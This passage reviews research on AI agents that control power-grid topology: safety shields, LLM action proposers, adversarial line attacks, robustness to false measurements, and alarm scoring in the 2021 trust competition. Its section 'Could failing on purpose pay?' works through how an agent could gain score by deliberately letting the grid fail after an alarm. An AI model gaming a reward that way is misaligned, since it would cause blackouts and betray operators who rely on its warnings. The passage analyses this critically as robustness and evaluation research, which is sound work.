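The shield guarantees that an action that passes its check will not leave any line above its limit at the next step, but only if the forecast for that step and the model of the grid are both right. This is narrower than Malik's description of safety in this design as an invariant, which always holds, however bad the policy is.

A shield with a limit of 0.98 leaves a margin of about 2%. If it predicts a loading of 0.98 and the real flow is 5% higher, the real loading is 1.03. To stay safe with errors of up to 5%, the shield would have to block every action with a predicted loading above 1/1.05, or 0.95. A wider margin means more blocked actions and less use of the lines, and it still covers only errors up to the size the designer expected. In the wind farm example, the error is 34% (1.11 instead of 0.83).

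Errors in the grid model are harder to handle, because a margin on line loading doesn't help with a quantity that the shield never checks. A shield that checks only thermal limits would have approved the line reconnections that raised the voltage before the Iberian blackout. It could also wrongly approve an action if the model has an incorrect thermal limit or the wrong position for a switch.

Tests in Grid2Op can't reveal errors in the shield's model, because the shield predicts an action's effect with the same equations the simulator uses to calculate it. Malik acknowledges that a real system would need fast, reliable substitute models or conservative approximations. The shield's usefulness would then depend on how large the model's errors are on a real grid.

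The one-step horizon is also a limitation, even when the forecast and model are perfect. An action can be safe for the next five minutes and still leave the grid in a layout that the agent can't change in time. Malik suggests looking several steps ahead, particularly to catch overloads that develop slowly.

The shield doesn't check N-1 security either, so it would accept the earlier example of three lines at 80% loading. A stricter shield could simulate the failure of each line after each proposed action. On the 59-line grid this would take 60 power flow calculations per action instead of one, which is feasible for a few candidates but not for tens of thousands. It might also reject every available action as insecure, in which case the designer has to decide what the agent should do.

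### Language models as guides and proposers

In 2026, several groups used large language models for grid control, and all of them relied on a simulator to check the model's suggestions. Zhang and colleagues used a language model only during training. Every 200 training steps, the open-source model Qwen-2.5-7B reviews some past actions that earned the agent a low reward. The model receives a description of the grid, including overloaded lines, abnormal voltages and waiting times, and suggests a different busbar assignment. Grid2Op then simulates the suggestion, and the agent learns from the simulated result alongside its original experience. The program discards invalid suggestions.

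The trained agent runs without the language model, so a wrong suggestion cannot directly cause harm during operation. Training, however, took 35 hours instead of five and used up to 80 GB of graphics memory instead of 16.

On the 118-substation grid, the agent survived an average of 357 steps, or only about 30 hours of a week. This was the best result in the comparison, ahead of ACE with the safety critic (271 steps) and a standard learning algorithm (92 steps). Overloads occurred in 0.42% of the agent's time steps.

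On the 36-substation grid, the agent with the language model survived an average of 1,028 steps, about twice as long as the standard algorithm. This figure is hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues say their test episodes on that grid lasted only 864 steps. Replacing the language model with a simple program that simulates a few plausible remedies and picks the best lowered the overload rate from 0.82% to 0.45%, but it also cut average survival to 514 steps.

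A language model can also propose actions during operation. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) consider power shutoffs during wildfire weather, when a utility takes lines out of service so that they can't start a fire. Operators may then be able to serve more customers by disconnecting up to three further lines. Chehade and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to propose which ones. They first trained it to imitate the solutions of an optimiser that uses the DC approximation, then trained it further on 440 pairs of proposals, where one proposal in each pair led to better voltages than the other.

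The language model can answer only with a list of lines to open or "do nothing". A program checks that the answer is in the right format, that each line is available, and that the proposal stays within the limit of three. It then tests the proposal with a DC calculation and, optionally, an AC power flow. The system can generate several proposals and choose the best one that passes. If none passes, it does nothing.

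These checks are necessary. Before the additional training, the AC power flow had no solution for half of the language model's proposals. Training reduced this to less than 10%, but a small conventional neural network trained on the same optimiser solutions had the lowest failure rate. When both produced a workable plan, the language model with voltage training had lower typical voltage penalties than the small network. The small network's plans also varied more in cost and were occasionally very expensive. Feasibility is therefore not the main reason to use a language model. Chehade and Zhu also value that operators could interact with it in ordinary language.

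As with Malik's shield, doing nothing isn't necessarily a safe fallback. After a shutoff removes several lines, the grid may already be overloaded, and it will stay overloaded if every proposal fails.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, an agent built on GPT-4o. It checks a simulated grid for overloads and for voltages more than 5% from nominal, applies a remedy and runs the power flow again. It repeats this for up to 50 rounds, stopping early if no violations remain. In one example, it disconnects a line in the first round. In the second round, it finds overvoltage at two junctions and reduces generator settings to correct it.

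This works in a simulator because a bad attempt has no consequences. On a real grid, every attempt would switch real equipment, and the overvoltage between the first round and the second could disconnect a power plant. The agent would first have to find the whole sequence in simulation and check that the grid stays within its limits after every step.

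## Does an agent still work when lines fail or conditions change?

An agent that runs a familiar grid well may still fail when a line disconnects without warning. It may also fail when demand, generation or the grid's layout differs from what it saw in training, or when its measurements are wrong. Researchers use "robustness" to mean the ability to handle any of these problems, but each needs its own test. For example, an agent that copes with a lost line still depends on accurate measurements of the remaining lines.

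### How the opponent chooses a line

Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe the opponent they designed for the second 2020 competition. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnects one line for four hours, during which the agent can't reconnect it. The opponent can choose from only ten of the grid's 59 lines. Those ten also go out of service for maintenance, so agents had already encountered such outages in training.

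The opponent chooses a line to attack with a probability proportional to ρ/α, where ρ is the line's present loading and α is its average loading over time. Suppose it is choosing between line A, which has a loading of 0.9 and an average of 0.6, and line B, which has a loading of 0.5 and an average of 0.25. Their weights are 1.5 and 2, so the opponent picks B with a probability of 2/3.5, or 57%, even though A is closer to its limit. Dividing by the average spreads the attacks over all ten lines and makes them harder to predict.

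The organisers made the opponent's attacks less regular in 2021, as Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. Attacks still came about once a day, but at irregular intervals, and lasted between two and eight hours. The opponent could attack some lines up to four times as often as others. All entrants faced attacks at the same times and for the same durations, but not always on the same lines, because line loadings depend on each agent's earlier actions.

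The opponent attacks one line at a time partly because N-1 security concerns the loss of a single element. The organisers also worried that a more aggressive opponent would make the competition unrealistic and discourage entrants. An agent's record against this opponent therefore gives little information about how it would handle two independent faults close together, which a storm can easily cause.

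### Training against an opponent

In adversarial training, an agent practises in a simulator while an opponent works against it. Ideally, the agent's policy π maximises the expected total reward while the opponent's policy ψ minimises it:

max over π, min over ψ: E[Σ R(t) | π, ψ]

An agent that can withstand the best possible opponent can withstand any other opponent with the same powers. Omnes and colleagues used a fixed opponent instead, because training an opponent would have required a variety of reliable agents to train it against. They hoped agents would learn in advance to prepare for line failures and so wouldn't have to simulate every failure during operation.

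To see whether this worked, they ran agents from both 2020 competitions with and without the opponent. The three agents from the second competition appear to be Baidu's, Huawei's and State Grid's, judging by their user names and scores.

| Agent | Competition had an opponent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
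| State Grid | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Program that only reconnects lines | – | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The agent from the competition without an opponent lost two thirds of its score, while Baidu's lost 14%. This fits the idea that adversarial training helps, but Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that one such agent isn't enough to establish it. The agents also differ in many other ways.

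A second test measured how well each agent kept the grid prepared for line failures. At every step of the 24 test weeks, with the opponent switched off, the researchers simulated the loss of each of the ten lines. A line scored 1 if its loss caused no overload and 0 if it did. They weighted the results so that the worst 20% of lines counted for 95% of the total. A grid that can withstand nine of the ten failures therefore scores about 22% of the maximum, and one that can withstand eight scores 5%.

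Baidu's agent did best in almost every week. Huawei's and State Grid's did little or no better than the program that only reconnects lines, despite their much higher competition scores. Omnes and colleagues think these two agents relied on correcting problems after a failure, which the test doesn't measure. Because the European rule counts available remedies, relying on them may still be safe if the agent finds one in time.

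*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) went further and used RL to train the opponent. The opponent's reward was the negative of the agent's. It could disconnect a line every 50 steps, or nearly six times a day, and choose from about a sixth of the lines. The researchers first excluded from its options any lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

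On the 36-substation grid, the winner of the second 2020 competition survived all 864 steps of a three-day episode without attacks, but an average of 104 steps with random attacks and only 7 with the learned opponent. Pan and colleagues then gave Kaist's agent, the winner of the first 2020 competition, extra training against different opponents. The table shows the average number of steps it survived, using the worst of three evaluations for each trained agent.

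| Extra training against | No attacks | Random attacks | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random attacks | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Attacks weighted by line flow | 776 | 91 | 39 |
| Learned opponent | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training with random attacks helped only a little against random attacks and not at all against the learned opponent. Training against the learned opponent improved every result, including the one without attacks. Even so, the agent kept the grid running for only a little more than a day under attack. Pan and colleagues left for later work a harder test in which the opponent and the agent keep retraining against each other.

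An opponent trained against Kaist's agent also worked against other agents, so it had probably learned which lines were critical. Its attacks cut the survival of Kaist's agent from 790 steps to 18, and that of the agent that came third in the same competition from 451 to 98. This reversed the order of the two agents, so a ranking from calm conditions can be misleading.

### Agents that prepare for the next failure

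A more direct approach is to include possible failures when choosing an action. *Managing power grids through topology actions* adds such a search to Huawei's design. For each candidate action a and each line l in a chosen set, it simulates the action together with the loss of that line and records the highest loading anywhere on the grid. It then selects the action whose worst case is least bad:

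a* = argmin over a of [max over l of ρ_max(a, l)]

Suppose one action lowers the highest loading to 0.80, but losing a certain line would then raise it to 1.25. Another action lowers it only to 0.90, but no single failure would raise it above 0.97. A greedy agent takes the first action, and an N-1 search takes the second.

Lehna and colleagues used the search to compile 300 actions, which their agent tries before Huawei's original 208. They tested the agent on the 24 weeks of the 2020 robustness track with 30 random seeds.

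| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Huawei's agent without learning | 38.44 |
| With the N-1 actions | 41.88 |
| With the N-1 actions and a return to the original layout | 48.90 |
| Learned version with both | 49.12 |

Returning to the original layout added about 7 points, twice as much as the N-1 actions did. Learning added 0.22, which was not statistically significant. Neither of the two best agents finished more than four of the 24 weeks under every seed.

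Returning the grid to its original layout doesn't always help. When Van der Sar and colleagues tested PPO agents against an opponent on the 14-substation grid, the agents completed no episodes and survived for about 5% of the time steps, with or without the return rule. The rule applies when the grid is calm, so it may have little effect on agents that fail so early.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) tests N-1 preparation more cleanly. It compares a greedy agent with an N-1 agent, which minimises the highest loading after the loss of any one line, in day-long episodes on a 14-substation grid. Without outages, the greedy agent completed 99.7% of days and the N-1 agent 100%. When an opponent removed a random line for four hours twice a day, the figures were 82% and 92%, so a test without outages would have missed nearly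 all of the N-1 agent's advantage.

The N-1 agent took an average of 4.7 seconds per decision, compared with 0.7 for the greedy agent. On a larger grid with 118 substations, checking every substation choice against the loss of each line would be impractical, taking about three hours at the simulator speed given earlier.

De Jong and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to imitate the two agents. Their best network completed 88% of days with outages and took about 4 milliseconds per decision. When they added a simulation check and handed control to the N-1 agent whenever a line exceeded its limit, the combination completed 95%, more than the N-1 agent alone. This may be because the training data left out the days on which the original agents had failed.

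### Why surviving random outages is weak evidence

Suppose an agent always keeps the grid in a state where losing one particular line causes a blackout. If the opponent attacks seven times a week and picks at random from ten lines, each equally likely, it misses that line in 0.9⁷, or 48%, of weeks. The agent would finish nearly half its weeks without ever being N-1 secure. Simulating the loss of each line would reveal the problem at the first step. It would also cover the 49 of 59 lines that the opponent never attacked in the 2020 competition.

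One such check isn't enough, because line loadings change throughout the day. Checking the grid immediately after a failure also doesn't show what the agent might do next. A fuller test would disconnect each line at many times and let the agent respond.

In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) found a line in the 2022 competition environment whose loss was fatal. They ran three agents through 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times each and collected 39,635 failures. In 4,057 of these, about 10%, the opponent had disconnected the line between substations 21 and 22. The remaining lines nearby overloaded, and a cascade followed in fewer than three steps. None of the agents could prevent it. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error and suggest that future agents may need to be able to cut demand.

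An average survival rate does not show whether an agent fails when one particular line is lost. Two equally good agents may score differently because the opponent attacked that line more often in one agent's test. For a transmission system operator, the more important finding would be that the grid was never N-1 secure, however long the agent usually kept it running.

The same study shows that agents can replace one kind of failure with another. Disconnected, overloaded lines were the main feature of 56% of the do-nothing agent's failures, but only 12% of failures for the two agents that rearranged substations. Around 60% of those two agents' failures instead belonged to a group in which the layout had moved far from the original, with an average of 5.5 substations changed. Their overall failure rate was still about 70%, compared with 99% for doing nothing.

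Short episodes can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent completes 95% of days and each day is independent, its chance of completing 28 days in a row is 0.95²⁸, or 24%. At 88% per day, the chance is only 3%.

### Unfamiliar demand, generation and layouts

Most tests use demand and generation data that the agent hasn't seen, but it usually comes from the same scenario generator as the training data. Agents for small grids handle such tests well. Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, trained agents with PPO on a 14-substation grid and tested them on unseen episodes. They compared an ordinary neural network with graph neural networks, which represent the grid as connected points and combine information from neighbouring points. A graph neural network can apply the same learned calculation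 when the connections change.

The best of ten graph designs had one point for each busbar in use. Its agents completed 96.7% of episodes and survived 99.3% of time steps. Agents using a much more detailed design, with a point for every piece of equipment, completed only 86.7% of episodes but survived 94.3% of time steps. The second figure overstates their safety, since they lost the grid in more than one episode in eight. The ordinary neural network completed 92.9% of episodes, but its results varied far more between training runs than those of the best graph design.

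Larger changes in conditions are harder for agents to handle, as the unfinished high-renewable weeks on the 2020 adaptability track showed. Even a software update may hurt an agent's performance. Lehna and colleagues left Huawei's original learned agent out of their 2023 comparison, partly because it did poorly under all 30 seeds on a newer version of Grid2Op. They don't explain why it did poorly.

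De Jong and colleagues trained neural networks on data from the complete 14-substation grid and six versions that each had one line missing. They then tested the networks on unfamiliar layouts, with either of two other lines out of service. Their graph network included links to equipment on the other busbar of the same substation, so it had information about what a switching action could connect.

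| Neural network | Same choice as the expert, familiar layouts | Same choice, unfamiliar layouts | Days completed with unfamiliar outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.7% |
| Graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.0% |
| Graph, trained on these outages | – | 80.7% | 92.7% |

The "expert" is the simulation-based agent that the networks learned to imitate. The ordinary network's agreement with the expert fell by more than half on the unfamiliar layouts, but it still completed 84% of days, probably because several actions often work. With the simulation check and the N-1 agent as a backup, the ordinary network completed 94.5% of days and the graph network 95.4%. A good check can therefore make up for much of a network's failure to generalise. However, the test was fairly mild, since each unfamiliar layout differed from the complete grid by only one line.

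*Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that its model made accurate predictions for most single outages without being trained on them, but an N-1 check has to cover every single outage. After training on small grids, the model could also be adapted to grids with up to 2,000 buses, but only with further training on the larger grid.

As noted earlier, Malik's test on a larger grid without retraining was too easy to show much. Malik also doesn't explain how a neural network trained on a 20-line grid could run a grid with 59 lines, since an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs.

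### Wrong measurements

In the tests so far, the agent receives accurate measurements, but on a real grid, sensors fail and attackers may alter data. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, developed a test that changes what the agent observes but not the grid itself. They define robustness as the ability to maintain performance under natural or hostile disturbances, and resilience as the ability to prepare for disturbances, adapt to them and recover quickly. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but gives no detailed method for measuring robustness.

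They used three programs to disturb the measurements.

- The random program mimics faulty sensors. At each step, with a probability between 20% and 100%, it picks one value for generation, demand or line flow. It sets the value to zero a fifth of the time and otherwise multiplies it by a random factor. The error lasts 30 minutes on average.
- The gradient program shifts values by up to 10% at every step to make the agent's preferred action look worse. Tjhay and colleagues cite earlier research that found standard error checks can't detect changes of this size. To find the most damaging direction, the program raises and lowers each value slightly and observes how the agent's preference changes.
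- The learned program uses RL to decide when to attack and how. It can replace up to three values with zero or a very large number, or make small shifts that push the agent towards a particular action.

The robustness metrics compare an undisturbed run (marked u in the formulas below) with a disturbed, or perturbed, run (marked p). The sums run over time steps, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

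| Robustness metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Lost reward | Σ R_u − Σ R_p |
| Changed decisions | Σ 1[a_p ≠ a_u] |
| Similarity of two decisions | (V + C) / 2 |
| Steps before the grid fails | Σ 1[state is legal] |
| Reward per action | Σ R / Σ 1[a ≠ do nothing] |
| Sensitivity to measurement i | Σ 1[a_p ≠ a_u and i is disturbed] / Σ 1[i is disturbed] |

The gradient program alters every measurement at every step, so for the last metric a measurement counts as disturbed only if its change is more than one standard deviation from the average change.

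The similarity score combines the switching changes in two actions with the substations they affect:

C = ½ (k + k′/2)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

V = ½ (m/m₁ + m/m₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of changes in each action, k is the number of identical changes, and k′ is the number of changes that move the same equipment to different busbars. The actions affect m₁ and m₂ substations respectively, and m is the number that both affect.

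Suppose the agent would normally connect a generator and a line to busbar 2 of a substation. With a faulty measurement, it connects the generator to busbar 2 but the line to busbar 1. Each action makes two changes. One is identical in both actions and the other is almost the same, so C = ½ × 1.5 × 1 = 0.75. Both actions affect the same substation, so V = 1. The similarity is (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875. If the faulty measurement had led the agent to rearrange a different substation, the similarity would be 0. The formula divides by zero if one of the actions is to do nothing, and Tjhay and colleagues don't say how they handle this case.

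The resilience metrics describe how far performance falls and how it recovers. Time, h, is in episodes and starts at h_p, when the disturbances begin. The reward is lowest at h_min and reaches its highest point after that at h_max.

| Resilience metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Area between the reward curves | Σ ∫ (R_p − R_u) dh, from h_p to the last episode |
| Degradation time | h_min − h_p |
| Restoration time | h_max − h_min |
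| Lowest reward | min Σ R, from h_p onwards |
| Highest reward after the low | max Σ R, from h_min onwards |
| Similarity of grid states | Σ s_p s_u / (√Σ s_p² × √Σ s_u²) |

The last formula is the cosine similarity, summed over all the values that describe the grid. It equals 1 when the two states are the same.

Tjhay and colleagues tested one learned agent, which Lehna and colleagues developed from Huawei's design, on the 14-substation grid. They averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 28 days and measured recovery in time steps within an episode. Each percentage in the table is the chance of a new random error at each step.

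| Result | Random, 20% | Random, 100% | Gradient | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of changed decisions | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Reward: degradation time (steps) | 479 | 431 | 476 | 424 |
| Reward: restoration time (steps) | 527 | 405 | 467 | 518 |
| Reward: area per 1,000 steps | 47 | 78 | 10 | 109 |
| Grid state: restoration time (steps) | 331 | 304 | 452 | 1,057 |

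With random errors at 20%, the agent survived about 95% as long as it did with correct measurements. Its total reward and survival stayed above 90% of normal in most of the random and gradient tests. But random errors made it take many more actions for the same reward, which on a real grid means more wear on switchgear. The learned program cut reward, survival and reward per action to less than 30% of normal. The gradient test also showed that the agent was especially sensitive to line flows and to demand at one substation.

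The learned program's success doesn't prove that a hidden attack would work as well. A basic plausibility check should easily catch some of the program's changes, such as setting a measurement to a very large number. Tjhay and colleagues don't separate the damage caused by these changes from the damage caused by small shifts.

The resilience results should be read alongside survival. The learned program caused only 0.38 drops in reward per 1,000 steps, the fewest of any test, yet it did the most harm. Once an agent has lost the grid, it can't have more drops or recover. Some reported values are also unclear. The grid-state results include extremes above 3, although cosine similarity can't exceed 1.

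The study doesn't set pass marks for any of the metrics and proposes working them out with the people who make the decisions. A safety shield wouldn't remove the need for such tests, because on a real grid its simulation starts from the same measurements the agent uses. If a faulty sensor shows an overloaded line at half its true loading, the shield may approve an action that sends even more power through that line.

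## Can an agent warn its operator before it fails?

The two best agents in the 2021 competition each lost control of the grid in eight of their 24 test weeks. Such an agent could still help an operator if it warned early enough for someone to take over. RTE's researchers and their partners designed that year's competition, "L2RPN with trust", to test whether agents could do this.

In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot and colleagues write that transmission system operators will not deploy fully autonomous agents any time soon, because running a grid demands such high reliability. They argue that an imperfect agent can still become trustworthy if the human operator knows when to take over. Suppose one agent fails in eight weeks out of 24 but always gives half an hour's warning, while another fails in only four weeks but never gives a warning. The operator can do other work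 between the first agent's alarms but would have to supervise the second constantly, which they suspect is physiologically impossible.

When an agent rarely needs help, its operators tend to stop following what the grid is doing, so if they suddenly have to take over, they don't know what has gone wrong or where. Frequent warnings would keep them involved but also take up attention they need for other work.

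The organisers chose to have the agent raise an explicit alarm, much as an automated car signals its driver to take over. The agent could instead have attached a confidence level to every action it proposed, leaving the operator to interpret it.

### Credibility, reliability and intimacy

The competition's organisers based their model of trust on Charles Green's "Trust Equation", from the book *The Trusted Advisor*. In this model, trust requires high levels of three qualities, and *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022) matches each one to a part of the competition.

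- Credibility increases when an agent is transparent and explains its proposals. In the competition, an alarm had to come at the right time and name the region where the trouble would start.
- Reliability means acting consistently in similar situations and recognising the limits of one's abilities. The competition measured it by how well the agent ran the grid and whether it gave warnings before failures.
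- Intimacy is the quality of the relationship over time, which depends on relevant interactions and few misunderstandings. The attention budget, a limited stock of alarms, stood in for it.

The budget is much simpler than intimacy. Marot and colleagues describe intimacy as growing after a relevant warning, shrinking after a needless one, and shrinking a lot after a failure without warning. But every alarm uses the same amount of budget, whether or not it was useful.

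The competition had no operator to take over after an alarm, and the alarm itself had no effect on the simulated grid. The competition therefore tested whether agents could predict their own failures, but not whether a warning would help an operator prevent a blackout.

### The attention budget

Each alarm uses 1 unit of the agent's budget. At every five-minute step without an alarm, the budget grows by 1.5/288, or 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget can raise three alarms in a row, but must then wait 16 hours before raising another. Over a longer period, it can raise an average of 10.5 alarms a week.

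The competition used the 36-substation grid, divided into three alarm regions, and attracted 100 participants. CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021) lists a reward of $13,000.

### Scoring an alarm

Each test week received an alarm score. An agent that finished the week got 100 points, and one that lost the grid without a valid warning got −200. If it lost the grid after a valid warning, the printed formula gives

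100 × (1 − Δ/25) × F

where Δ is the difference in minutes between the alarm and the ideal time, 35 minutes before the blackout. F is 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if it didn't. If an agent raised several valid alarms, only the best one counted.

To be valid, an alarm must be raised between 60 and 10 minutes before the blackout. The organisers thought ten minutes was too short for an operator to study the problem, and that an alarm more than an hour ahead was not selective enough. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the operational score 70%, weights that also appear in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores*.

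The organisers can't have used the printed formula, because it doesn't match the published scores for two alarms in the final test. The winning agent raised an alarm 40 minutes before a blackout in November, so Δ was 5. The formula gives 80 points for the right region and 53 for the wrong one, but the published score is 64. The runner-up raised an alarm 15 minutes before a blackout in February, so Δ was 20. The formula gives 20 points for the right region and 13 for the wrong one, but the published score is 24.

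Both scores fit a squared penalty:

100 × (1 − (Δ/25)²) × F

If F for a wrong region is exactly two thirds, the November alarm earns 96 points for the right region or 64 for the wrong one, and the February alarm earns 36 or 24. The same formula fits all nine valid alarms that the two best agents raised.

| Minutes before blackout | Alarms | Published score | Printed formula (right / wrong region) | Squared formula (right / wrong region) |
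|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2 | 56 | 60 / 40 | 84 / 56 |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | 80 / 53.3 | 96 / 64 |
| 35 | 2 | 100 and 66.7 | 100 / 66.7 | 100 / 66.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 42.7 | 40 / 26.7 | 64 / 42.7 |
| 15 | 1 | 24 | 20 / 13.3 | 36 / 24 |

Grid2Op's documentation supports this reading. The general-purpose alarm reward in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* uses the same squared penalty, but it halves the score for a wrong region. The competition had a separate scoring class, which may explain the different factor. Marot and colleagues still give the linear formula in the July 2022 journal version.

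An alarm exactly ten minutes before the blackout, at the edge of the window, earns nothing for its timing, and the code then treats it as no alarm. In the competition, such alarms scored −200, although the printed formula would give 0. An alarm one step earlier, at 15 minutes, earns 24 or 36 points.

Warnings had a large effect on the total score. A perfect warning in one of the 24 weeks adds 3.75 points (0.3 × 300/24) compared with no warning. Keeping the grid running to the end of a week adds 2.3 points through the operational score compared with only matching the do-nothing agent.

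### What the best agents warned of

| Agent | Operational score | Alarm score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 59.80 | 51.94 | 57.45 |
| SupremaciaChina | 54.69 | 31.17 | 47.63 |
| maze-rl | 54.18 | 29.61 | 46.81 |
| IndigoSix | 45.57 | 6.17 | 33.75 |
| lujixiang | 42.21 | −5.50 | 27.90 |

Marot and colleagues conclude that the competition gave teams enough incentive to work on alarms. But the top five would have finished in the same order on operational score alone, and agents that keep the grid running earn high alarm scores without giving any warnings. Xd_silly's 16 finished weeks contributed 66.7 points to its average alarm score over the 24 weeks, and its eight failures lowered that score.

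The published scores for individual weeks don't quite match the leaderboard. With each finished week counted as 100 points, they average 55.4 for Xd_silly and 41.1 for SupremaciaChina. The difference doesn't change the order, and Marot and colleagues don't explain it.

Xd_silly gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and SupremaciaChina before four of its eight. In six of the other seven failures, the agent's best alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, one step too late. This often happened just after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line. In the seventh, SupremaciaChina's alarm came 75 minutes ahead, which was too early.

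By the squared formula, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region. Random guesses among the three regions would have been right about three times. With so few alarms, the agents may not have been worse than chance, but there's no sign that they could tell where a failure would start.

The organisers' averages also allow a rough estimate of how many alarms earned no points. Xd_silly raised 0.63 alarms a day over about 132 days of keeping the grid running, or roughly 83 in total, and five earned points. SupremaciaChina raised 0.78 a day, or about 106 in total, and four earned points. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real dangers that the agent then dealt with. Even so, an operator who stopped work for every alarm would usually have found that no blackout followed.

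The two agents decided when to raise an alarm in different ways. Xd_silly used a neural network to predict how actions would affect line loadings, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the most promising ones. It raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would clear the overloads. SupremaciaChina looked for the best immediate action in a prepared list. Its alarm rules checked for overloads and disconnected lines, and a learned model estimated how appropriate an alarm would be. Adding this model to the rules improved the agent's alarm score by a few points in validation tests.

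Looking ahead helped Xd_silly save its budget, which was too low for an alarm (less than one unit) only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for SupremaciaChina. In one January week, for example, SupremaciaChina used its budget early, made a long series of switching actions that left six substations out of their original layout, and lost the grid on the third day without a valid warning. Xd_silly survived the same difficulty with four actions. It lost the grid 95 minutes before the end of the week, and had enough budget left to raise an alarm 20 minutes before the failure.

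The agents' alarms were sometimes well timed by luck. In two other weeks, both agents raised their last alarm 35 to 45 minutes before the blackout, but they had run out of budget, and Marot and colleagues think they would probably have raised another alarm if they could. The organisers concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet, mainly because they weren't selective about when and where they raised alarms.

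### Why capable agents are harder to predict

To find out whether simple rules were enough, Marot and colleagues tested two sets of alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios. The first set raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The second also simulates the loss of each line the opponent can attack. It raises an alarm if the predicted loading exceeds a threshold and there has been no recent alarm.

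They paired each set with a passive agent that never acts and with a capable one that simulates many actions to find a remedy. Neither agent finished any scenario, so each test had 24 failures to predict.

| Agent | Valid warnings, first set | Valid warnings, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Capable | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

With the passive agent, an overload during a line outage almost always leads to a blackout because the agent does not respond, so the state of the grid is enough to predict the failure. The capable agent clears many of these overloads. Alarms based only on the grid's state would therefore warn of dangers that soon disappear, and may use up the budget before a real failure approaches. The remaining failures also have more complicated causes, and some happen so soon after an attack that a valid warning would have to precede the attack.

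The second set of rules is meant to give such early warnings, but it simulates the loss of a line without the agent's response. In the earlier example of three lines at 80% loading, losing one overloads the other two, so the rule could raise an alarm. If the capable agent can relieve them in time, the alarm is unnecessary. A better rule would have to simulate the agent's response and check whether it works.

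A high warning rate therefore doesn't show that an assistant is good. If all 21 of the passive agent's warnings were perfect, its alarm score would be 62.5, higher than Xd_silly's 51.94. It still wouldn't win, because doing nothing earns an operational score of 0, which would leave its total at only 18.75.

### Could failing on purpose pay?

An agent that is certain to finish the week gains nothing by causing a blackout, because even a perfect warning earns no more than the 100 alarm points it would get for finishing. This may not hold for an agent at risk of failing.

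Suppose an agent used its last unit of budget 35 minutes ago on an alarm that named the right region. The grid is in trouble but still running. The agent has three possible results for the week, with illustrative operational scores.

| Result | Operational score | Alarm score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout now | 20 | 100 | 44 |
| Blackout later, without a valid warning | 40 | −200 | −32 |
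| Week finished | 80 | 100 | 86 |

If the agent continues and has a 50% chance of finishing, its expected total is 27. Letting the grid fail now would give it 44. With these numbers, continuing gives the higher expected total only if the chance of finishing is above 64%. For a real operator, an agent that lets the grid fail to make its prediction come true would be useless.

Grid2Op's general-purpose alarm reward blocks the easiest way of doing this. It gives the lowest possible score unless the blackout involved overloaded lines disconnecting, so an agent can't score better just by cutting off a town. Even if the competition's scoring class had the same condition, an agent could still leave an overload alone until the line disconnected.

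Marot and colleagues found no sign in the failed weeks that either agent had lost the grid on purpose. They call this reassuring, but by their description, both agents chose their switching actions to relieve overloads. Neither seems to have learned those actions from the alarm score, so neither would have learned to exploit it. An agent trained by RL on the combined score would be a stronger test.

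### The 2023 alert

For the 2023 competition, RTE replaced the alarm with an alert about particular lines. An agent now had to identify the lines whose loss it couldn't handle, instead of predicting when a blackout would happen, which depends partly on random attacks. An agent can use simulation to look for such lines. An example agent from RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each line the opponent can attack and raises alerts for the worst cases.

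According to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, Grid2Op evaluates alerts once per attack, based on whether the grid survives the next 12 steps, or one hour. The default rewards are:

| Result within an hour of the attack | Alert raised beforehand | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout | +2 | −10 |

If the opponent attacked several lines during the hour before a blackout, the reward depends on the share of those lines for which the agent had raised alerts. With two attacks and one alert, the reward is −4, halfway between +2 and −10.

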